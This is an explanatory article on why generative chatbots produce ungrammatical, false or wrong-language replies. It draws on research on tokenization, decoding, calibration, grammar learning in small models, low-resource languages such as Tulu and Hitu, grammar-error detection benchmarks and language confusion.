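# Why generative chatbots make grammatical errors and give unreliable answers, and what reduces both

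## How a generative chatbot forms a reply and the errors it can make

A generative chatbot is a computer program that converses by composing each reply piece by piece, using patterns learned from a large body of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. The older alternative, a retrieval-based chatbot, selects its reply from ready-made responses. Nobody checks a generative chatbot's sentences beforehand, so they can be ungrammatical, or grammatical but untrue. The first neural chatbots, around 2015, had both faults. Bad grammar has since become rare in widely written languages such as English, but false statements persist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) observes that language models avoid spelling mistakes and many other errors, yet even the latest ones still produce plausible falsehoods.

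### The claim from the 2016 tutorials

Programmers who learned to build chatbots in the late 2010s often first encountered the subject through a comparison of retrieval-based and generative models. Denny Britz gave a much-repeated version in April 2016, in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning for Chatbots, Part 1*. Britz wrote that retrieval-based models make no grammatical mistakes because people wrote their responses by hand, while generative models need huge amounts of training data and are "quite likely to make grammatical mistakes (especially on longer sentences)". The sequel, WildML's *Deep Learning for Chatbots, Part 2*, listed "irrelevant, generic or inconsistent responses" as another problem with generative models. Britz advised most companies to use retrieval because a grammatical mistake in a live product may drive users away. *Production Ready Chatbots* (2017) cited Britz on users' low tolerance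 for errors, and its subtitle, "Generate if not Retrieve", names a compromise between the two designs.

The generative systems Britz had in mind were sequence-to-sequence networks, such as the one Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le published in 2015. The design comes from machine translation. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, describes how researchers first treated a social media post as a sentence in one language and the reply as its translation. This proved considerably harder than translating between real languages, probably because a post has many plausible replies and its phrases do not line up with theirs. In the neural version, an encoder reads the message word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers, and a decoder then writes the reply from that list, also word by word. Attention, a later addition, lets the decoder use a new weighted summary of the message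 for each word it writes. These networks had to learn sentence structure from pairs of messages and replies, which gave them far less text than a language model is trained on today.

The other half of the claim, about retrieval, is true in a narrow sense. A retrieval model scores each stored response against the conversation so far and returns the one with the highest score. It therefore makes no grammatical errors beyond those already in the stored responses, but it can still choose a response that doesn't fit. For the sequel, Britz trained such a model on chat logs from support channels for Ubuntu, a computer operating system, and tested it by mixing the real response to a message with nine random ones. The model ranked the real response first 51% of the time, compared with 10% expected from guessing and 50% for a simple comparison of shared words.

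Papers kept repeating the claim after newer systems had replaced the ones it described. *Seq2Seq AI Chatbot with Attention Mechanism* (2020) repeated that retrieval removes any worry about grammar and that word-by-word replies are prone to errors. *AI Based Chatbot* (2022) blamed the large training data for "significant grammatical errors", whereas Britz expected huge amounts of data to make generative models feasible. *Revolutionizing Customer Interactions* (2023), on chatbots that answer customers' frequent questions, lists the drawbacks of generative models as the training data and computing power they need and the risk of irrelevant or unsuitable replies, but does not mention grammar. Three papers are too few to represent the field, but the change is consistent with how the technology developed over those years.

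### Tokens, probabilities and training

Current chatbots run on large language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Most English tokens are whole words, but other languages are split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein. Splitting text into tokens can cause errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, but a model may receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as separate letters.

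Suppose a user types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" The program joins the question to the system prompt, a hidden text in which the developer sets the assistant's role and tone. It splits the combined text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers. From these lists, a neural network calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. "Charles" should get a high probability, and perhaps "The" as well. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If it picked "Charles", "Darwin" is now very likely. The program repeats these steps until the model generates a special end-of-response token. It doesn't consult a grammar or an encyclopedia at any step, unless the developer has connected the model to a search engine or some other tool.

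The probabilities come from training, and the first stage of it is pretraining. Developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before it. They score every prediction with the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | all preceding tokens)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.08 the loss is 2.5, and at 1 it is zero. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network to lower the average loss over the whole text. The formula doesn't measure grammar or truth directly, so training favors them only so far as they help predict what people wrote. Kalai and colleagues trace false statements to the statistics of this objective.

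Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly. Jurafsky and Martin show an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Instead of answering, it responded in flawless English with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. Instruction tuning trains the model on a large collection of instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two candidate responses, and training raises the probability of the preferred one. The last step rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, for example in mathematics. Only this last step has a built-in test of correctness. A preference is weaker evidence that a response is correct. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin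 adapt from a public dataset, about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the preferred response falsely states that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies", and the rejected response is a bare "Yes".

### Choosing the next token

Decoding is the procedure that forms text by picking tokens from the list of probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four tokens and the opening "So long and thanks for". The network gives each token a score. The program turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Before this step, it divides every score by a number called the temperature, τ.

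| Next token | Score | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so it returns the same text every time for the same input. Jurafsky and Martin describe greedy decoding's output as generic and often repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In a hundred runs at temperature τ = 1, it would produce "all" about 44 times, "the" 33 times, "your" 15 times and "that" 8 times. As the temperature rises, sampling shifts from nearly always choosing the most probable token toward choosing all tokens with equal probability.

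Plain sampling can pick absurd tokens because a real vocabulary, unlike the four-token example, contains many that would make no sense at a given point, and their tiny probabilities add up. If absurd tokens hold 2% of the probability at every step, a 50-token reply will contain at least one of them 64% of the time. *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The city of Paris is" and continues "accordion Tuesday gravel". The usual remedy is to exclude the least probable tokens. Nucleus sampling does this by keeping only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes to reach a set share of the probability, and drawing from those. With a share of 0.9, the four-token example keeps "all", "the" and "your", which add up to 0.92, and drops "that".

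Decoding can therefore spoil a sentence the model would otherwise have got right. Careful decoding prevents this, but it does much less to prevent factual errors. If the model gives a wrong date the highest probability, greedy decoding will return that date every time. Developers also cannot always adjust decoding now. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs them to leave out the temperature and both settings for cutting off the tail. They also cannot switch off "thinking", the reasoning the model may generate before the visible reply.

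### Calibration

A model works with probabilities, and it is calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches the share that are correct. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If a chatbot gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Even the calibrated chatbot has given 20 wrong answers. Calibration makes confidence informative, but this helps readers only if they are told how confident the chatbot is.

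Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. Suppose only two continuations are possible at some point in a text, and the first follows 60% of the time. A model that gives the first continuation a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98, while a model that gives it 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. Reducing the loss therefore tends to remove this simple kind of overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that calibration was worse after reinforcement learning (training by reward, a part of post-training).

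Multiple choice makes the measurement easy because each answer is a single letter. In free text, the probability of a token is not the probability that a statement is true. For example, a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* might split its probability between "Charles" and "The" as the first word, but name Darwin either way.

### Six kinds of error

Take the question "When did Charles Darwin publish *On the Origin of Species*?" The answer is 24 November 1859. A chatbot can fail on it in at least these ways:

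| Kind of error | Bad reply | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical | "Darwin publish it on 1859 the November." | The sentence breaks the rules of English. |
| Wrong language | "Darwin l'a publié en novembre 1859." | The user wrote in English and gets French. |
| Generic | "That's an interesting question!" | The reply would suit almost any question. |
| Inconsistent | "In 1859." Then, to "What year did the book first appear?": "In 1872." | Two wordings of one question get different answers. |
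| Unfaithful to a source | "According to your note, on 24 November 1859." | The user's note gave only the year. |
| False | "Darwin published it in 1869." | The date is wrong. |

The word hallucination usually refers to plausible statements that are false or lack support. Researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Faithfulness is agreement with a given document or conversation, and factuality is agreement with the world.

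A reply can have almost any of these faults without the others. "Darwin published it in 1869" is grammatical, in the right language and specific, but false. "Darwin publish it on 1859 the November" is bad English with the correct date. The unfaithful reply in the table is true, since the book did come out on 24 November, but it attributes to the note a day that isn't in it. If the user's note had misprinted 1859 as 1895, a chatbot that repeated 1895 would have been faithful but wrong. A test for one fault can therefore miss another, and a grammar checker would pass most of the bad replies above.

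This independence has limits. Two contradictory answers cannot both be true, so a chatbot that contradicts itself has stated at least one falsehood, though the contradiction does not show which answer is false. The generic reply is another exception, because it asserts nothing that could be false. Britz counted "I don't know" among the generic responses and treated it as a defect of systems that gave it whatever the question. Kalai and colleagues want models to give that response more often when their confidence is low. Whether the response is a fault or a merit depends on whether it reflects what the model can answer.

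The errors also differ in how well a model can learn to avoid them from examples. Kalai and colleagues compare a misspelled greeting ("Greatings") with a wrong birthday, and ask whether a program that has seen many labelled cases could recognise new errors of each kind. It can recognise new misspellings because the same spelling patterns recur across the language. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a program that has never seen a person's birthday cannot infer it.

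## Ungrammatical sentences

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of its language, regardless of what it says or whether it is true. Linguists usually take a descriptive approach, in which the rules are the patterns that native speakers follow when they talk and write, often without being able to state them. Academies, schools and style guides take a prescriptive approach, in which the rules are the ones they have written down. Most sentences get the same verdict under both approaches. For example, "Darwin publish it on 1859 the November" is ungrammatical under either.

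Fluency is how natural a text seems to a reader. The sentence "It is a book of the liking of which by me there is no doubt" is grammatical but not fluent. Style is the choice between grammatical alternatives, such as "buy" and "purchase".

By this definition, a sentence can be grammatical without making sense. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is meaningless but grammatical, because each word is of a kind that English allows in that position, and the plural "ideas" has the plural verb "sleep".

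Dialect makes grammaticality harder to judge. Some speakers in the southern United States say "I might could help you", which is grammatical in their dialect but not in standard English, so whether it counts as an error depends on which variety it is judged against. The same problem arises with vocabulary. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) gave chatbots a Javanese dictionary that mainly covered the variety spoken in Yogyakarta. A native speaker of the Arekan dialect then rated the output, and the unfamiliar words lowered the scores even though they were valid Javanese.

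Some grammatical errors are also common among native speakers. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, gives the Czech example "Musíme se vyvarovat těmto zbytečným chybám v budoucnu" ("We must avoid these unnecessary mistakes in the future"). The verb requires the genitive case, but the sentence uses the dative, which belongs with a near-synonym of the verb. An English counterpart is "if I was you" for "if I were you". Both are errors by the prescriptive standard, but not by the descriptive standard, which accepts any form that enough native speakers use. *M-GATE* follows the prescriptive standard but leaves out contested usages and forms that the authorities have come to accept. The choice of standard matters for chatbots because a model that learns to predict what people write also learns their habitual mistakes.

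### Why early models broke grammar

In the 1980s and 1990s, most language models were trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it. In these models, the probability of "her" after "out of" is the number of times "out of her" occurs in the training text, divided by the number of times "out of" occurs.

Kalai and colleagues show with two unfinished sentences why such a model must break grammar:

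- She lost it and was completely out of …
- He lost it and was completely out of …

The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The words that decide between them, "She" and "He", stand eight words back, and the model has only "out of" to go on. It must therefore give both sentences the same probabilities. Suppose it gives "her mind" a probability of q and "his mind" the remaining 1 − q. It then gets the sentence about the woman wrong with probability 1 − q and the sentence about the man wrong with probability q. If the two sentences are equally common, the error rate is

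½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

whatever the value of q. A model with q = 0.9 gets the woman's sentence right nine times in ten, but it also writes "He lost it and was completely out of her mind" nine times in ten. Any probability that it gives to other wrong endings pushes the error rate above one half, which is why Kalai and colleagues, who derive the result from a general theorem about language-model errors, state it as a minimum.

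More training text would give this model a better estimate of how often "her" follows "out of" in English, but its error rate would stay at 50%.

A model that counts strings of words can avoid some of these errors by using more preceding words, but it soon runs out of text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 100 million possible pairs, and a large collection of text will contain most of the common ones. Reaching back to "She" takes eight words, and there are 10³² possible strings of eight. Almost none of them occur anywhere, so the model has nothing to count. Adding "to be honest" in the middle of the sentence would require an even longer string, and Kalai and colleagues note that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the string.

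The sequence-to-sequence chatbots of 2015 did not have this fixed limit, because they read the whole message. But *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) points out that neural networks learn links between distant words less easily than links between neighbors. This fits Britz's warning about longer sentences, where words that must agree can be far apart.

### Why longer context and more text help

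In current language models, attention lets each position in the text draw directly on any earlier position within the model's context, so the word "She" is as available as the word "of". But the model still has to learn which earlier word matters.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced how one small model, Pythia-70M, makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model has 70 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of what a commercial chatbot has. Given "the men in the park", it should continue with a plural verb such as "are". But the nearest noun, "park", is singular, and a trigram model would predict the verb from "the park" alone. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal numbers into a short list of active features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They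 found features that correspond to "plural noun", to "plural subject of the main clause" and to "generate a plural verb".

When they removed these features from the subject noun, the model produced singular verbs, and the opposite intervention turned singular verbs into plural ones. Features for the singular had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results. The model has learned something like a rule, which marks plural subjects and carries the mark to the verb, so it doesn't need to have been trained on the exact phrase "the men in the park are" to get the verb right.

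Invented words are a good check on this, because no model can have memorized their plurals. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested people and language models on such words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Overall, the models were about as accurate as the people. People did worst in English, while the models did significantly worse in Catalan than in the other three languages. The size of a language's community predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did, presumably because larger communities write more text for the models to learn from.

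Chatbots learn grammar well from text because every sentence is an example of it. Football reports, recipes and hotel complaints all show that plural subjects take plural verbs. Even a false sentence, such as "The moons of Mars are made of cheese", shows this. A grammatical rule may therefore appear millions of times in the training text, while a particular person's birthday may appear only once. This is a large part of why training on more text nearly eliminated grammatical errors but not factual ones.

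### How often chatbots make grammatical errors

No count of grammatical errors in ordinary chatbot replies seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Solinsky and Pakhomov write in their introduction that even smaller models "rarely, if ever" generate ungrammatical sentences, though the content may be nonsensical or false. They give no figures, but their remark matches what users of English-language chatbots can observe, which may explain the lack of a count.

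Two studies are related to this question but were designed to answer another. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh helped mark passages in chatbot answers that they found culturally or linguistically wrong. *JuICE* was designed to test how well language models detect cultural errors, so it does not estimate how often chatbots make grammatical errors.

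*Imitating Mistakes in a Learning Companion AI Agent for Online Peer Learning* (2025) describes a study partner designed to make mistakes like its users' own, including wrong tenses and confusions of singular and plural. The users' sentences had 6.34 errors on average, the imitating agent's had 6.16, and those of the agent used for comparison had 0.47. The comparison agent's low average is consistent with the view that chatbots write more correctly than many of their users, but one small experiment with a specialized agent can't establish a general error rate.

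### What a small model never learned

If models learn grammar from large amounts of text, a model trained on little text should still have gaps in its grammar. To look for these gaps, Manna and colleagues trained OPT, a language-model design from Meta, on 100 million words, an amount chosen to be closer to a child's experience than the much larger collections used for commercial models. They tested it on BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in 67 classes of 1,000 pairs each. The two sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical respect, as in "Which paper did Jason file before he read the report?" and "Which paper did Jason file the report before he read?"

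The test compares the model's perplexity on the two sentences, without asking it any questions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The model gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity.

Manna and colleagues saved the model at intervals during training and compared the average perplexities early and late. In 34 of the 67 classes the model favored the grammatical sentences early and continued to do so. In 9 it began wrong and later corrected itself. In the remaining 24 it was wrong in both periods, although one of these classes came right at the very end. That leaves 23 that the model never learned. They include these constructions:

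| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives like "irritating" or "tough" | Patrick is irritating to talk to. | Patrick is about to talk to. |
| "Ever" in a question | Had Bruce ever left? | Bruce had ever left. |
| Agreement across a relative clause | The boys who met Natalie are tired. | The boys who met Natalie is tired. |
| Reflexive pronouns | Carlos said that Laura helped him. | Carlos said that Laura helped himself. |
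| "What" and "that" before a missing object | Ann knows what Bob bought. | Ann knows that Bob bought. |
| Question word split from its noun | Whose hats did Ann wear? | Whose did Ann wear hats? |

The pair about Patrick comes from Manna and colleagues, and the other pairs illustrate the same constructions. The model also failed on several classes of "island constraints", the rules about which parts of a sentence you can ask about. It learned the class that includes the example about Jason's paper, but only by a small margin.

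To explain the model's wrong preference, Manna and colleagues suggest that a network early in training behaves roughly like a bigram model, which resembles the trigram model but predicts each word from only the one before it. In a large collection of American English, "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating". Judged only by its pairs of neighboring words, the bad sentence about Patrick has an average perplexity of 96.1 and the good one 1,351.2. To detect the error, the model has to connect the missing object of "talk to", at the end of the sentence, with a word near the beginning. In their account, it becomes able to do this only after the wrong preference is established. The model's preferences mostly settled about a fifth of the way through training.

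This explanation is still a hypothesis. Manna and colleagues judged by inspection whether word-pair frequencies were misleading in each class, and had not yet built the bigram model that would test the explanation properly. Of the 24 classes with persistent errors, they considered 14 suitable for a judgment, and 12 of those fitted the explanation. Of the 34 classes the model learned early, they considered 30 suitable, and all 30 fitted.

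Some of the failures also come from flaws in the test. One pair contrasts "Robert has saluted" with "Robert has gone to". The ungrammatical sentence uses much more common words, so a preference for it is weak evidence about grammar. Manna and colleagues set aside five of the 24 classes for reasons of this kind and another five because the model barely distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The remaining 14 are better evidence of a real gap.

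The result also doesn't carry over directly to current chatbots. This model scored lower overall than GPT-2, a model from 2019, and lower than a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it. A model that prefers the worse of two sentences also wouldn't necessarily write it, since it could produce something simpler instead. But the study shows that 100 million words can be enough for a model to learn the common patterns of English and too few for rarer ones, particularly where the neighboring words are misleading.

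### Languages with little text

Most languages have far less than 100 million words of digital text. One is Tulu, which over 2 million people speak on the southwest coast of India. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, Devadiga and Chopra (2026) asked three models to converse in it. With only an instruction to reply in Tulu, 15% to 25% of the models' output was grammatically correct. The models kept using words from Kannada, a related language with much more digital text.

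Devadiga and Chopra did not retrain the models. They put the missing knowledge into the prompt, which grew to about 2,800 tokens. It contained a description of Tulu grammar, with verb tables, case endings, pronouns and word order, and a list of 50 forbidden Kannada words with the Tulu word to use instead. The final version also had 10 to 15 sample exchanges and a checklist for the model to go through before replying. The prompt used a consistent spelling in Latin letters, since Tulu written in the Kannada script drew the models toward Kannada. Grammatical accuracy rose with each addition:

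| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| With grammar notes | 63% | 62% | 58% |
| With grammar notes and forbidden words | 72% | 70% | 65% |
| Full prompt | 85% | 82% | 78% |

They also removed one part of the full prompt at a time. Without the grammar notes, GPT-4o fell from 82% to 58%, but Llama fell only from 78% to 70%. Removing the list of forbidden words led to a drop of 7 to 10 points. Removing either the sample exchanges or the checklist led to a drop of no more than 3 points, which is odd, because the last step in the table added 12 or 13. Perhaps either part can provide most of the benefit without the other.

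In another experiment, Devadiga and Chopra gave Gemini deliberately false grammar rules, and its accuracy dropped from 85% to 38%, so the model was evidently following the notes. But the program that checked the grammar used the same rules as the original prompt, so it would have marked a sentence that followed the notes as correct even where the notes were wrong about Tulu.

Human ratings provide some protection against that. Three native speakers rated the replies without knowing which prompt had produced each one, and the average grammar score rose from 2.1 to 4.3 out of 5. However, they had helped to write the grammar notes, so they were not fully independent either. The fluency score reached only 3.6, and the replies sounded translated. The prompt seems to have made a large difference, but the exact percentages are less certain. The three models are also old now, and newer ones may make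 fewer errors to begin with.

Writing a grammar for every language would be slow, but dictionaries and word lists already exist for about 70% of the world's languages. Sinanta and colleagues tested whether a dictionary can serve a similar purpose. Their prompts contained three sentences or paragraphs written by a native speaker and 300 dictionary words with their English meanings. About a tenth of these words were very common, and the rest were rarer and connected with a topic. The model had to write new text using whichever words fitted.

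They compared this with a plain request and with a request that included only the three examples. The models were Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, all with reasoning switched on, and two native speakers of each language rated the results from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for five-word sentences:

| Language | Plain request | With examples | With examples and dictionary words |
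|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.99 | 4.99 | 4.97 |
| Vietnamese | 4.67 | 4.86 | 4.54 |
| Javanese | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.74 |
| Minangkabau | 3.50 | 3.89 | 4.32 |
| Acehnese | 3.07 | 3.64 | 4.34 |
| Hitu | 1.79 | 2.28 | 3.39 |

The raters scored fluency, so the numbers mix grammar with word choice. The dictionary helped most in Acehnese and Hitu, the languages with the least text, although the Hitu dictionary had only 1,347 entries. It made the results worse in Vietnamese and Javanese. The Vietnamese dictionary contained valid but uncommon words and lacked some everyday ones, so the models wrote correct sentences that sounded strange. For whole paragraphs in Vietnamese, the rating fell from 4.72 with a plain request to 3.54. The extra material seems to help where a model is weak in the language and hinder where the model's own vocabulary is better than the dictionary's.

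Developers who can't read these languages may get unreliable results if they use another model to check the output, because a model that writes a language badly may also fail to detect bad writing in it. Sinanta and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate texts in Indonesian and Hitu. Its ratings for Indonesian were close to those of the native speakers, but it scored the Hitu texts an average of 1.19 points too high on a five-point scale.

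### Detecting errors in 30 languages

M-GATE, published by Burkert and colleagues in August 2026, tests how well models notice errors. It covers 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, in languages ranging from English to Fijian and Dzongkha. Each language has 100 sentences, 50 of which contain an error. The model receives one sentence at a time and must answer yes or no to whether the sentence has any grammar or spelling issues.

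The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses four counts: errors the model flags (true positives, TP), errors it misses (false negatives, FN), correct sentences it accepts (true negatives, TN) and correct sentences it flags (false positives, FP).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A score of 1 means every answer is right, 0 means the answers are no better than chance, and −1 means every answer is wrong. By convention, a model that always answers "yes" scores 0, although half of its answers are right.

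Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result. It flagged 78% of the sentences with errors and accepted 58% of the correct ones. For 100 sentences, half of them with errors, this comes to 39 true positives, 11 false negatives, 29 true negatives and 21 false positives. It therefore judged 68% of the sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The formula gives 900 divided by 2,449, or about 0.37, close to the model's published average of 0.36 across the languages. The median model scored −0.02.

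These figures overstate how badly models do on typical sentences, because Burkert and colleagues chose hard ones. Professional linguists wrote sentences, tried them on five models, and kept a sentence only if at least two of the five got it wrong. The team then picked the hardest of these. A model that makes the same mistakes as those five can therefore score well below chance, as Qwen 3-235B did with −0.34. Models are better at finding ordinary errors. On a sample of sentences that the linguists had checked but the team had not picked for difficulty, models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.36 to 0.94 and GPT-5.5 from 0.18 to 0.90.

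On average the models flagged only 44% of the faulty sentences, and they missed errors more often than they raised false alarms. Burkert and colleagues attribute part of this to training. The linguists built many of the faulty sentences around mistakes that native speakers often make, so the same mistakes are common in the training text, and a model that has learned how people write will accept them. For example, a model that accepts the Czech dative described earlier fails by the prescriptive standard, but it may accurately reflect how Czechs write.

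Reasoning before answering improved most models' scores. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 without reasoning to 0.18 with a lot of reasoning, while Mistral Small 4's fell by 0.28. Accuracy also varied when a model judged the same 100 sentences three times at its default temperature, typically by 22 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

M-GATE tests whether models detect errors, which is a different skill from writing without them. A model can miss a wrong case ending in someone else's sentence and still use the right one in its own. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions may also understate what a model has learned. Their employer, RWS, sells language services, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that machines can't yet replace human reviewers. They did publish the much better scores on ordinary errors, which counts in their favor. The low scores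 are still a reasonable warning for anyone who wants a chatbot to proofread a contract in Finnish.

The other half of M-GATE has the models write, but it scores meaning rather than grammar. A model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three other models judge how much of the original meaning remains, which gives a score from 0 to 1. Every language gets the same 100 English sentences, so these scores, unlike the grammar scores, are comparable across languages.

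Translation quality closely followed the amount of text available in each language. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a language's average score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in share counts equally. German makes up about 6% of the collection and scored 0.88, while Fijian makes up 0.0001% and scored 0.29.

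Maltese is the main exception, scoring around 0.74 despite a share of only 0.003%. Burkert and colleagues point to its status as an official language of the European Union, which has produced a supply of good translations, so the quality of the text matters as well as the quantity. The gap between languages is narrowing. Across successive models, the average score for the ten languages with the least text rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74.

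## Replies that switch into the wrong language

A model can reply in the wrong language even when it writes the requested one well. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) named this fault language confusion. It can affect a whole reply, as when a user asks a question in Arabic and gets the answer in English, or just one line or one word. A model that writes poor Tulu because it was trained on little Tulu has a different fault, since it lacks the ability to write the requested language well.

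A correct reply can contain foreign words. Bilingual people often alternate between languages in conversation, which linguists call code-switching, and a chatbot sometimes has to do the same, as when a user asks in Arabic for a Python program or in English about a line of Chinese poetry. Borrowed words have become part of the language that took them in. Korean took "keompyuteo" from the English "computer" and writes it in Korean letters. Names such as "iPhone" often keep their Latin letters in languages that use other scripts. The right language for a reply can also be uncertain. *OLA* (2026) deals with users who mix languages in their messages and don't say which one they want back, so the model has to infer it.

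### When it happens

Marchisio and colleagues tested models in 15 languages. They ran a language detector on each line of a reply and passed the reply only if every line was in the right language. These are the average pass rates for four of the models:

| Model | User writes in the desired language | User asks in English for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% |
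| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Command R+ | 99.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

Much of the problem came from post-training in English. Across six languages, the base model of Llama 2 70B passed 98.5% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 6%. When Marchisio and colleagues tuned the base model of Command R, its pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8% with only English examples, but rose to 98.3% when a tenth of the examples were in other languages. So a little multilingual data can almost remove the problem for users who write in their own language, but it made no difference when the request was in English and the reply had to be in another language.

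Naming the language in the prompt also helps. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, had Llama 3 8B summarize news articles. When the prompts were written in the desired language but didn't tell the model to use it, 98.5% of the summaries meant to be in Hindi and 99.6% of those meant to be in Korean came out in the wrong language. An explicit instruction cut these rates to 0.4% for Hindi and 27.3% for Korean.

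Newer models switch into the wrong language less often, but they still do it. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models on translating English sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters. GPT-5-Chat inserted Latin letters in 0.67% of its translations and Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57%. The rates were 0.35% and zero for Claude Sonnet 4, and 5.07% and 2.27% for Qwen3-235B. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models in 23 languages as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. All five kept to the user's language less consistently in the languages with little training text. In a sample of the failures, 91.2% of the switches were to English.

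Hard problems can also trigger a switch, at least in small reasoning models. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered Bengali problems in Bengali 98.1% of the time at the easiest level and 0.5% at the next. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, although the problems were harder. On Swahili problems, its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7%. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solves more problems when it switches to a language it reasons in better. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, gave at least 90% of its answers in the right language in all eight languages, even at the hardest level, though much of its reasoning was in another language.

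Automatic scoring can make language confusion look like hallucination, because it can mark a correct answer as wrong when it is in the wrong language. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put a Hindi sentence before English trivia questions, telling the model that the sentence was irrelevant and should be ignored. Llama 3.1 8B still used the Hindi script in 58% of its answers, while four other small models did so in at most 1.2%. A program that compared the answers with a list of accepted English ones marked most of the Hindi-script answers as wrong. Marwah and colleagues then read 148 Hindi-script answers to questions the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, and found that 120 were still correct, such as "Colombia" spelled in Hindi letters.

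### The confusion point

The confusion point is the place in a reply where the first token of the wrong language appears. Marchisio and colleagues examined nine of them in Command R's replies to Chinese prompts. Nucleus sampling chose from an average of 1.6 tokens per step overall but 3.6 at the confusion points, where the probability was also spread more evenly among the tokens. In one reply, sampling drew the English word "called" even though it was only the third most probable token, with a probability of 0.22.

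The later tokens build on this one, so one bad draw can turn the rest of the reply into English. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) took replies in which Llama 3 8B had switched languages and replaced the token where the switch began with the one that a multilingual version of the model would have produced. This raised the share of replies entirely in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%.

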